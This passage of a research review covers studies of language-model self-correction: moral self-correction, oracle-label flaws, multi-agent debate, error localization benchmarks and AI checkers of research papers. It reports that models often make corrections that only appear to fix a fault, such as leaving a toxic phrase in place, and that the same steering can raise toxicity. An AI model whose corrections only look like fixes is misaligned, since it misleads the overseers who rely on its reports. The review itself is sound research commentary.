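Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why performance levels off instead of swinging back and forth. They propose that a prompt activates a "latent concept", in this case a moral or an immoral orientation, which then influences the answer. Write *x* for everything in the prompt, *y* for the answer and *c* for the concept:

**p(y | x) = p(y | moral, x) × p(moral | x) + p(y | immoral, x) × p(immoral | x)**

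On this account, repeated moral instructions make the moral concept dominant, the model becomes less uncertain about its answers, and the answers stabilize. For written text, the researchers measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied across possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the options.

To measure the concept, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones using a model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then measured how closely the hidden states during self-correction matched the direction given by the classifier's weights. Changes in this measure predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall. Uncertainty generally declined over the rounds, but a later version of the work, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large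 Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), reports that performance stopped improving before uncertainty reached its minimum.

Liu and colleagues describe the activated concept as "irreversible", which is misleading. When they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states immediately became more toxic, despite the earlier moral instructions. The model seems to follow the most recent instruction.

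The 2024 version also gives a mathematical argument for convergence, but it contains a mistake. In the argument, each round multiplies the probability of the moral concept by two numbers smaller than one, so the probability shrinks toward zero. Yet the argument requires the moral concept to remain more probable than the immoral one. With only two concepts, the probabilities add up to one, so the more probable concept cannot fall below one half. The leveling off is an experimental result that still lacks a proof.

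### Is the correction superficial?

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposes the "superficial hypothesis" that models find a shortcut to a more acceptable answer without recognizing what was wrong with the first one. Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, an open model without safety training.

Part of their evidence is that hidden states changed little. In the network's later layers, values ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is less toxic. On the multiple-choice questions, self-correction made the output of the attention heads, which relate words to one another, less biased. But from the second round on, it made the feed-forward layers, which researchers often regard as a store of knowledge, more biased than they were without the instruction.

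This evidence is weaker than it looks. In one condition, the researchers put the correct answer in the instruction. The model then answered every question correctly, but its hidden states still resembled those for biased statements, which the researchers took as a sign that the correction was superficial. But the questions describe stereotyped situations, and a model would also have to represent a stereotype internally to recognize it. Small changes in hidden states can also matter. In the same study, a classifier given only the differences in hidden states could predict with 88% to 98% accuracy whether one instruction would succeed where another had failed.

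The behavioral evidence is stronger. Liu and colleagues looked at 300 detoxification attempts and found that in 87% of them the model tended to add inoffensive text and leave the toxic phrase in place. In their example, the model writes that the goalkeeper Hope Solo was suspended for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". Over two revisions it adds that many people found the remark insensitive and that Solo apologized, but it keeps the insult. The example is not ideal, because deleting the insult would leave the suspension unexplained.

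Later studies asked models directly about the fault. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined BBQ questions that a model had answered correctly after the instruction. When asked whether the biased answer stereotyped a particular group, the model was right in only 63% to 67% of these cases, even though guessing would often succeed on a yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on texts that describe a situation, state that it involves a stereotype, and give the right action. Removing the statement about the stereotype usually improved self-correction, while removing the action made it much worse.

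The 2024 study of whether the ability is innate found a similar gap. Self-correction reduced the toxicity of Mistral 7B's answers more often than the model correctly picked the less toxic of two of its own answers. Comments from another model reduced average toxicity from 0.053 to 0.022, while the instruction alone reduced it to 0.043.

The corrected answers can still be right. A reader doesn't need to think about stereotypes of old people to see that a text doesn't say who was uncomfortable with a phone. But a model that fixes its answer when told to avoid bias may still be unable to report which answers were biased, and this matters for oversight. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to address this by training models to infer what a statement implies and why it is inappropriate, and reports that both diagnosis and correction improve.

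### A small internal shift can be enough

*Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether the change in hidden states affects the output. Unlike Ganguli and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had each of six open models (2.6 to 7 billion parameters) answer first without a moral instruction and then revise. For Qwen2.5-7B, a request to be respectful and non-toxic reduced average toxicity from 0.57 to 0.19 in the first revision, and three more revisions reduced it only to 0.15.

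Lee and colleagues then subtracted the average hidden state during the first answer from the average during the revision. This shift pointed in a similar direction to the difference between toxic and non-toxic text, even when that text came from an unrelated collection. A request to be more concise produced a weaker match. Next they gave the models a plain prompt, with no instruction and no earlier answer, and added the shift to the hidden states. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the written request did. The comparison favors the added shift because the researchers report its best result over several layers and strengths. The experiment still shows that changing the hidden states in this way can itself reduce toxicity.

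It also suggests that the earlier answer is not essential. The shift also occurs on a first attempt, so the revision request seems mostly to move answers in a general direction, without the model needing to locate a fault. That direction can also be harmful. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to be offensive, its toxicity rose from 0.02 to 0.78 in one revision. Ganguli and colleagues had already warned that people could invert their technique.

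### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, which can help them notice a stereotype without an instruction but can also lead them to adopt one. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that stereotypes in the reasoning sometimes led to biased answers on BBQ. Turning the reasoning off made performance worse, and the length of the reasoning was a poor predictor of bias. A prompt that targeted the specific ways the reasoning went wrong reduced bias, which fits the idea that the improvement comes from naming the fault.

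The effect depends heavily on the model. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning, bias fell sharply in the GPT and Claude models (by 0.41 on the study's scale for Claude), but the changes for Gemini and Llama were small and not statistically significant. Reasoning had the largest effect on an association between race and guilt, and almost no effect on one about skin tone.

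Reasoning models can also fail to recognize the fault. In Liu and colleagues' study of innateness, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble telling its better answers from its worse ones.

### Less biased answers, less biased models

An instruction changes only the answers given with it. Ganguli and colleagues' largest model had a BBQ bias score of about 0.03 with the instruction and reasoning, but it still scored about 0.20 when a user asked the question without them. Constitutional AI changes the model's default behavior by training it on the revisions. However, the researchers showed better behavior only on the kinds of requests they tested, and the training has side effects. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their model overly harsh, or led it to add stock phrases telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

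Someone also has to decide what counts as a corrected answer. In Constitutional AI, the researchers chose the 16 principles in what they called an ad hoc way and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redo them. On Winogender, Ganguli and colleagues could steer their largest model either to avoid gendered pronouns or to match the real share of women in each job. They say the right choice depends on the context.

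The people and programs that score the answers make such decisions too. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless refusal. The researchers suspect this instruction narrowed the measured gap between their helpful-only model and the one trained on human labels of harm, which often refused evasively. Lee and colleagues used two toxicity classifiers to score answers. One of their prompts begins a sentence about a violent attack on a child. The revised sentence still includes the attack but dwells on the victim's fear, and its toxicity score falls from 0.975 to 0.001.

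## 2023–2024: flaws found in the early evidence

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois repeated several of the best-known self-correction experiments and found three flaws in the earlier evidence. Some researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should revise. Some compared methods that used different amounts of computation. Others started from a first prompt that left out part of the task. Each flaw can produce a gain in measured accuracy even if the model never finds a mistake.

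Huang and colleagues chose three benchmarks on which others had reported gains. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion study, this time without the Wikipedia articles. They mostly kept the prompts from RCI and Reflexion and allowed up to two rounds of revision. They tested GPT-3.5 on every question but, to save money, gave GPT-4 only 200 random questions from each of the two larger sets.

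They also had to choose a version of GPT-3.5, because the earlier papers had not specified one. They used the June 2023 version because the March version almost always judged its first answer correct. The choice affects the measured accuracy, since a model that never changes its answers cannot lose accuracy by revising them.

### Correct answers as a stop signal

Huang and colleagues first let the models revise only wrong answers, as in the RCI experiments. They then ran the same loop without access to the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

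| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels, up to two rounds | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

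With the labels, all six scores rose. Without them, all six were lower after two rounds than before any revision.

To show how much the labels could do alone, Huang and colleagues calculated what would happen if random guesses replaced the model's revisions. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. After a wrong first answer, four remain, so two different guesses include the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 24.2% of the questions, and two guesses would repair half of those, lifting its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. If *x* is the accuracy before guess number *k*, then:

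**expected accuracy after guess *k* = *x* + (1 − *x*) / (5 − *k*)**

Guessing reaches 100% accuracy after four guesses. GPT-3.5's revisions, at 89.7%, were barely better than two guesses. GPT-4's revisions were less accurate than guessing, at 85.5% compared with 91.0%. GPT-4 corrected only 19% of its wrong answers, perhaps because it often repeated them, which the guessing rule doesn't allow.

An arithmetic problem has no short list of options, so the label reveals less about the answer, but using it still prevents the model from revising any right answer. Huang and colleagues accept this kind of signal in programming, where a computer can run tests on the code, but not in mathematics.

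### Why accuracy fell

After two rounds of self-correction without labels, GPT-3.5 had kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. Among the rest, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Two published examples show one change of each kind. In the first, a host has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the quarter twice and got nine bags, then corrected this to twelve on review. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 in 30 days. On review, it correctly calculated a cost of $2.50 per day, but multiplied that by 15 instead of 30 and changed the answer to $37.50.

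The fall on CommonSenseQA was much larger, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, so GPT-3.5 must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often have some connection to the question. One question is about the result of thrusting a sharp sword at a person while fencing. GPT-3.5 correctly chooses "puncture wound". When told to find problems with its answer, it writes that fencers normally use blunted swords and switches to "competition".

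Huang and colleagues also offer a more general explanation, that criticism pulls a model away from an already good first answer, but this fits a small decline better than the collapse on CommonSenseQA. The wording of the request probably contributed to the collapse, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Accuracy still did not improve when they tried two milder prompts, such as one to verify whether the answer was correct. But they report those results only for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where the original prompt had lowered accuracy only slightly, and they did not test whether milder wording would have prevented the collapse on CommonSenseQA.

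The small samples also limit what the GPT-4 results can show. On GSM8K, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 178 out of 200, a net loss that is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if it had corrected all nine of its wrong answers and spoiled 22 right ones, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if both kinds of flip were equally likely. On CommonSenseQA, the net loss was four answers, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of flips because 100 questions were too few.

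GPT-3.5's loss on GSM8K was also small, about 16 problems out of 1,319. The experiments are therefore good evidence that revision without labels did not improve results on these benchmarks. The evidence that it made them worse is strong in only two of the six cases, GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and GPT-4 on GSM8K.

### Debate against a simple vote

Multi-agent debate is another way to get criticism from a model. Several copies of the model answer a question, read one another's answers, and answer again. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported large gains from debate on 100 GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the whole test set with the same prompts, using three copies of the March version of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They then compared debate with self-consistency, a simple majority vote, using the same number of answers for both.

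| Method | Answers generated | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Self-consistency | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Self-consistency | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Self-consistency | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate scores more than six points higher than a single answer, but most of that gain comes from having three answers, since a vote among three independent answers already scores 82.5%. The six more answers that the copies wrote during the debate raised this by half a point, while six more independent answers raised it by 5.7 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is better understood as another way of reaching agreement among several answers, with the models voting, than as criticism that corrects errors. One likely reason the debate answers added so little is that the copies had read one another's answers, so their own were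 no longer independent.

Comparing methods by the number of answers somewhat favors debate, because it ignores the text each copy of the model has to read from the others. Ordinary self-correction does worse in the same comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round of self-correction, while a vote among three independent answers, which takes the same number of calls, scored 82.5%. The two figures come from different versions of GPT-3.5, but the versions' initial scores were within a point of each other.

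The comparison covered one model on one benchmark. Majority voting also needs short answers that a program can match, so it can't be applied in the same way to essays. The result therefore doesn't settle whether debate or critique is worth using for writing tasks.

### Requirements missing from the first prompt

In Self-Refine's CommonGen-Hard task, which involved writing sentences with 20 to 30 given words, ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues found that the first prompt contained ten worked examples, each a list of words followed by a sentence, but no instruction to use every word. That requirement appeared only in the feedback prompt, which included a question about missing words, so the model received part of the task only after writing its first draft.

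They wrote a new first prompt, without trying to optimize it, that called for a reasonable paragraph including all of the words. They then compared it with the original prompts on the June version of GPT-3.5:

| First prompt | Before self-correction | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| With the requirement to use all the words | 81.8% | 75.1% |

One call with the better prompt covered more words than seven calls with the original method. Running Self-Refine's feedback loop on the resulting drafts made them worse.

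The comparison has its own weakness, because the original examples each showed a single sentence, while the new prompt asked for a paragraph, which has much more room for 30 words. The example that Huang and colleagues print is about ten sentences long. The extra length may explain some of the new prompt's gain, and some of the later loss may come from feedback prompts designed for a shorter text. When the researchers used the original prompts, many outputs also failed for reasons such as formatting, and they had to regenerate those outputs. Still, the large difference between the two initial prompts shows that Self-Refine's original gain is not good evidence that a model can spot its own omissions.

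Kamoi and colleagues found more examples in the same literature. In some of Self-Refine's other tasks, including mathematics, coding and dialogue, they judged the revision prompts sound but the instructions or worked examples for the first draft weak or wrong. The revisions in Constitutional AI are flawed as evidence for a similar reason, because nobody had told the model to be harmless when it wrote its first answer.

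Huang and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into the first prompt as into the revision prompt. They think revision is useful when it supplies guidance that is hard to give in advance. This may explain, in their view, its success with safety and style, where it is hard to write one instruction that prevents every unsuitable answer. They also suggest dropping the word "self" from "self-correction" when the feedback comes from outside the model.

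### Three questions behind one claim

The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues at Penn State and the University of Illinois extended this criticism from a few papers to the whole literature up to May 2024. They argue that researchers had asked whether models can correct themselves without saying which of three questions they meant:

1. Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
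2. Can it improve that answer with the help of outside information?
3. Is the final answer better than other methods would give?

They define the best possible first answer as one produced with full effort and with everything the revision step can use. If web search is available during revision, it should also be available while the model writes its first draft.

The questions call for different experiments, and some papers switched between them without saying so. In the RCI paper, Kim and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers for arithmetic, which bears on the first question. For web tasks, they compared their agent with other agents, which bears on the third. Kamoi and colleagues sort study designs by the questions they can answer:

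| Design | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic: uses information that is unavailable in practice | RCI's reasoning tests, with correct answers | None of the three |
| Intrinsic: same model and same information in both steps | A model critiques its own solution | Whether it can improve its best answer alone |
| Fair, with outside information: the first draft also gets as much help as possible | Running a program, then repairing it | Whether outside information improves the best answer |
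| Unfair: only the revision gets the help | Searching the web only to check a finished draft | Only whether the final answer beats other methods |
| Cross-model: another model criticizes or revises | A small trained critic for a large model | Only whether the final answer beats other methods |

A system whose design is unfair in this sense can still be useful. For example, a system that searches the web to check a finished answer may be more accurate than one that never searches. But that comparison doesn't show whether searching before writing would have worked just as well. Running a program to check it counts as fair because the model has to write the program before it can be run.

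Their checklist turns these distinctions into rules:

- Every study should state its question and its design, and keep correct answers out of the loop.
- A claim about a model's own abilities needs an intrinsic design and strong prompts for the first answer.
- A claim about outside information needs a first draft that had the same tools and, where there was training, comparable training.
- A claim to beat other methods needs strong alternatives, such as self-consistency, at a similar cost in computation.
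- Researchers should preferably also measure the feedback itself, for example how often it identifies a real error.

By these standards, the survey found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers were unusually easy to check, such as the lists of names in Chain-of-Verification. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic.

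A second, shorter checklist applies to negative results, including those of Huang and colleagues. Researchers who report that self-correction fails should state exactly which claim their result refutes and use strong prompts for the correction step. Kamoi and colleagues note that most intrinsic studies, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple feedback prompts that could be improved.

The standard of a best possible first answer is also hard to apply. No one can prove that a prompt is the best possible, so a skeptic can dispute any gain by proposing a better one. Huang and colleagues add that when a person uses benchmark results to choose a revision prompt, the choice brings in outside feedback. Their objection reasonably guards against tuning prompts to a test, but applied strictly, it would let critics dismiss almost any successful prompt while accepting failures from a single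 prompt written with little effort. Requiring equal effort on the initial and revision prompts, and equal computation, is more workable because researchers can report how much of each they used.

Later work has adopted some of these rules. Stav and colleagues excluded tools, oracle labels and human feedback from their 2026 experiments. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers intrinsic, external and fine-tuned methods as separate categories.

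### The case for neutral prompts and zero temperature

The most direct reply to Huang and colleagues was *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), by Dancheng Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues. Dancheng Liu is a different researcher from Guangliang Liu, who studied moral self-correction. The paper attributes the earlier failures to leading prompts and random sampling, and reports that self-correction works once researchers remove both.

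A leading prompt can lower a model's accuracy without changing its knowledge. Suppose a model gets 75.9% of five-option questions right, and the prompt makes it change a tenth of its answers at random. It loses a tenth of its right answers, or 7.6 points. It also changes a tenth of its wrong answers, but only one in four of those changes lands on the right option, a gain of 0.6 points. Its accuracy therefore falls by 7 points. Pressure to change answers will lower the accuracy of any model that does better than guessing, unless the model can identify which answers to change.

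Liu and colleagues tested three sets of prompts. The first, taken from Huang and colleagues, asked the model to find problems with its answer. The second asked whether the answer was correct. The third avoided both wordings and asked the model to verify that the response was the most appropriate one. In one example, the question is where to find a snake in tall grass, and GPT-3.5 first answers "field". After the first prompt, it reasons that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". After the third prompt, it keeps "field".

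The counts for GPT-3.5 on all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions show the same effect:

| Review prompt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after revision (75.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to find problems | 32 | 149 | 66.3% |
| Question about correctness | 16 | 57 | 72.6% |
| Neutral request | 12 | 11 | 76.0% |

This is good evidence that the leading prompt caused most of the harm, but poor evidence that the model can correct itself. With the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 kept 97% of its answers, and its revisions raised the total number of correct answers by one. The recovery rate fell from 11% to 4% as the harm rate fell.

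The second part of the argument concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Huang and colleagues had used a temperature of 1. Suppose that, at this setting, the model has probability α of judging its answer correct. Liu and colleagues write the probability at temperature *T* as:

**p(judges it correct) = α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))**

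If α is 0.7, the model approves its answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% of the time at 0.5, and always at zero. Lower temperatures make the verdict more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the answer is wrong, the model will always approve it at zero, but would reject it 30% of the time at 1. A temperature of zero helps only if the more probable verdict is usually right, and it is disputed whether models can judge their own answers that well.

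The experiments support a modest effect of temperature for GPT-3.5 only. With the neutral prompt, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score by 0.1 points at a temperature of 0 but lowered it by 1.9 points at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 showed no steady decline until the highest setting. When the researchers kept its first answers fixed and varied only the temperature of the revision, its largest gain came at 1.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was more stable because it reasoned before giving a verdict, while GPT-3.5 gave the verdict first and then justified it.

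Temperature can't explain the original failures, either. When asked to find problems, GPT-3.5 lost 7.6 points at temperature 0 and 8.8 at temperature 1. Huang and colleagues had measured a much larger loss, 38 points, with the same prompt on an older version of the model, so the size of that loss seems to have been partly due to the version they used.

### How much of the gain remains

Across six benchmarks, neutral prompts raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points in each of the four main models. Liu and colleagues report these averages as statistically significant, but the gains are concentrated in a few sets of questions. GPT-3.5's percentages correspond to a net gain of 38 correct answers out of about 3,500, including 16 on 100 HotpotQA questions and 11 on about 200 sports questions. On the remaining questions, its accuracy rose by about a third of a point. Its HotpotQA accuracy rose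 from 31% to 47%, far more than its accuracy elsewhere, so the cause may be something other than better checking, such as a change in how it phrased its answers.

Some of the larger gains also started from unusually poor first answers. On 200 CommonSenseQA questions, revision at zero temperature raised GPT-4's score from 81% to 84.5%. But its first answers scored between 84.5% and 86.5% at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.2, so the revised answers were no better than its first answers at those temperatures. In a separate test of Qwen 2.5 models, a model with 14 billion parameters gained 14 points on GSM8K, but its first answers had scored 74.5%, compared with 85.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic than a smaller one from the same family, so a problem with the prompt or answer format may have lowered its first score.

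The paper has no error bars, although Liu and colleagues warn that GPT-4's answers vary a great deal even at zero temperature. Their own GPT-3.5 results include two sets at zero temperature with the request to find problems, which give 66.3% and 68.1% on the same benchmark. That difference is larger than any of the average gains.

Liu and colleagues also did not compare revision with independent answers using the same amount of compute. One of their experiments suggests that revision would have done poorly in that comparison. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA questions without writing out its reasoning, revision raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% when it wrote out its reasoning in the first answer and did not revise. Liu and colleagues liken self-correction to chain of thought. If that is right, a better first prompt can provide much of the same benefit, as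 Huang and colleagues had argued.

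## Finding a mistake and fixing it are different abilities

When revision lowers accuracy, the model may have failed to notice its mistake, or noticed it and failed to fix it. Huang and colleagues measured only the end result, which can't distinguish these two failures. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They first had models identify the step where a piece of reasoning goes wrong, a task known as error localization. They then gave a model the location of its error and had it try again.

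### A collection of marked solutions

Tyen and colleagues needed mistakes whose position nobody would dispute. They had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the solution as free of mistakes. At least three people read each one, and they agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket puzzles, a program did most of the marking. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions. For the first four puzzles, the researchers chose the sample so that 85% of the final answers were wrong.

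In one solution, PaLM 2 has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". It leaves out "hypochlorite" in step 4, but the word returns in step 5 and the final list is correct. A program that compares only final answers would miss this mistake. Such cases were common in the puzzles about working out an order, where 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake but 45 had the right answer, so at least 39 reached the right answer despite a mistake.

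### GPT-4 was right about half the time

A model got credit only if it named the step containing the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none. Tyen and colleagues tried three ways of asking. The model either read the whole solution and named a step, judged each step with a yes or no, or wrote out its reasoning about each step before judging it. The table gives the percentage of solutions each model judged correctly.

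| Model | Whole solution | Each step | Each step, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30.1 | 48.3 | not tested |
| PaLM 2 | 17.1 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.4 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

PaLM 2 was the only model checking its own work, and it never judged more than a quarter of the solutions correctly. GPT-4 was checking another model's solutions, so its score of 52.9% does not measure self-critique.

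More careful checking did not reliably help, because every extra judgment is another chance of a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, it will approve a sound 12-step solution only 54% of the time. Tyen and colleagues found that accuracy on mistake-free solutions fell considerably as they moved from one judgment per solution to a written argument about every step. The effect also varied greatly between puzzles. With written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly judged 90.7% of the solutions to object-tracking puzzles but only 10.3% of the solutions to ordering puzzles.

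### What changed when the model had the location

To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues used a method they call backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution at temperature 0.
2. The human annotation supplies the location of the first mistake. If there is no mistake, the solution stays as it is.
3. The program deletes the faulty step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 writes up to eight new versions of that step at temperature 1. The program uses one that differs from the original.
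4. PaLM 2 finishes the solution from there at temperature 0.

The model never writes a critique, and its prompt doesn't explain what was wrong. Any second attempt might succeed by luck, so the researchers also ran the method with randomly chosen locations.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired: true location | Random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
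| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Working out an order | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Using the mistake's true location raised the recovery rate to between 1.7 and 3.5 times the rate with a random location. This is good evidence that trouble locating mistakes was limiting self-correction. It is weaker evidence that models "can correct" their errors, as the paper's title claims, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. The method replaces only one step, so a second mistake later in the solution can still make the answer wrong.

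The location is also a kind of oracle label, because it tells the program which solutions to leave alone. Even so, some right answers became wrong. In these cases, as in the word-sorting example, PaLM 2 had made a mistake but still reached the right answer, and retrying the faulty step produced a wrong one. At the two rates for object tracking, gains and losses would balance at an initial accuracy of about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 99% initial accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

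They also mixed true mistake locations with wrong ones to estimate how accurate a checker would have to be to help. On most puzzles, the gains exceeded the losses once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right, a higher accuracy than even GPT-4 achieved. A small classifier, tested on each puzzle after training on the other four, beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy was only 6% to 38%.

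### Harder mathematics and better checkers

A year later, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the same task on harder problems. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, written by twelve open models. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first error. Even they found this difficult, so the researchers gave them reference solutions and discarded about 30% of the cases, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed.

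In one problem, the solver must find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then treats the cosines of θ and 180° − θ as equal, when they have opposite signs, and gets 28° instead of 152°. A checker has to locate the step with this sign error.

Zheng and colleagues score the checker separately on solutions with errors and solutions without them. Write *e* for its accuracy on the first group and *c* for its accuracy on the second. The final score is their harmonic mean:

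**F1 = 2*ec* / (*e* + *c*)**

A checker that approves every solution has *e* = 0 and scores zero, no matter how many of them are sound. A checker that approves 90% of sound solutions and locates 40% of the errors scores about 55%.

| Model | Grade school (GSM8K) | Competition (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
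| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best two, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini, were early reasoning models. o1-mini scored higher on the hardest set than GPT-4o did on grade-school problems. All four models are now old. By the end of 2024, the low scores from 2023 were already a poor guide to how well the best models could find mistakes.

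The annotations also identified reasoning errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems that had correct final answers, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Studies that check only final answers therefore miss many of the mistakes a self-critique should find, especially on hard problems.

Researchers then made the task harder in other ways. *Hard2Verify* uses open-ended problems, where a proof step must be adequately justified as well as correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert-marked errors from five fields and found that experts still outperformed the top models on some of them. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the first error in a student's work even when given the reference solution. A reference solution makes it easy to see that the final answer is wrong, but the student may have taken a different route,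 so the first difference between the two solutions isn't necessarily an error.

### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

The highest score of 2026 comes from an economics paper, *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). The two economists, both at the University of Zurich, wanted to check 1,000 papers that AI systems had written for their Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project. The papers estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Having skilled people check them all would have cost too much, so the economists drew up a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and used it to test automated checkers.

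The main measure is recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds. The first reasoning models had a recall of about 30%. By February 2026, the best models found five errors in six, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July 2026, about eighteen months after the 30% result. The price of the cheapest checker with 50% recall also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% comes from Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's single-error pool, in which each paper has one known error of a type on the CRED list. Recall fell when a paper had several errors, as bad papers usually do. The checkers' confidence ratings were too unreliable to determine which papers needed human review. The 99% is also not comparable with the earlier results from BIG-Bench Mistake and *ProcessBench*, where a model lost credit for rejecting sound work as well as for missing errors.

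Recall ignores false alarms. If a paper has one error and a checker reports it along with nine problems that don't exist, the checker's recall is 100%, but its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is only 10%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, but with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching precision figure for the 99% recall.

Precision is also harder to measure, because someone must decide whether each new objection is valid. OpenAI describes this problem in a post about its code reviewer. The test set contains only problems that people had already identified, so OpenAI can't use it to check whether anything else the reviewer reports is a real problem.

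Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes *The Economist*'s account that the AI checker found errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them. A single false alarm about a severe error is enough to put a sound paper among the 842. *The Economist* also had the firm Refine review 100 papers accepted by leading journals, using several AI models and a human check for serious errors. One in ten had a grave error. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. One reason is that the human check could have removed false alarms from the second count.

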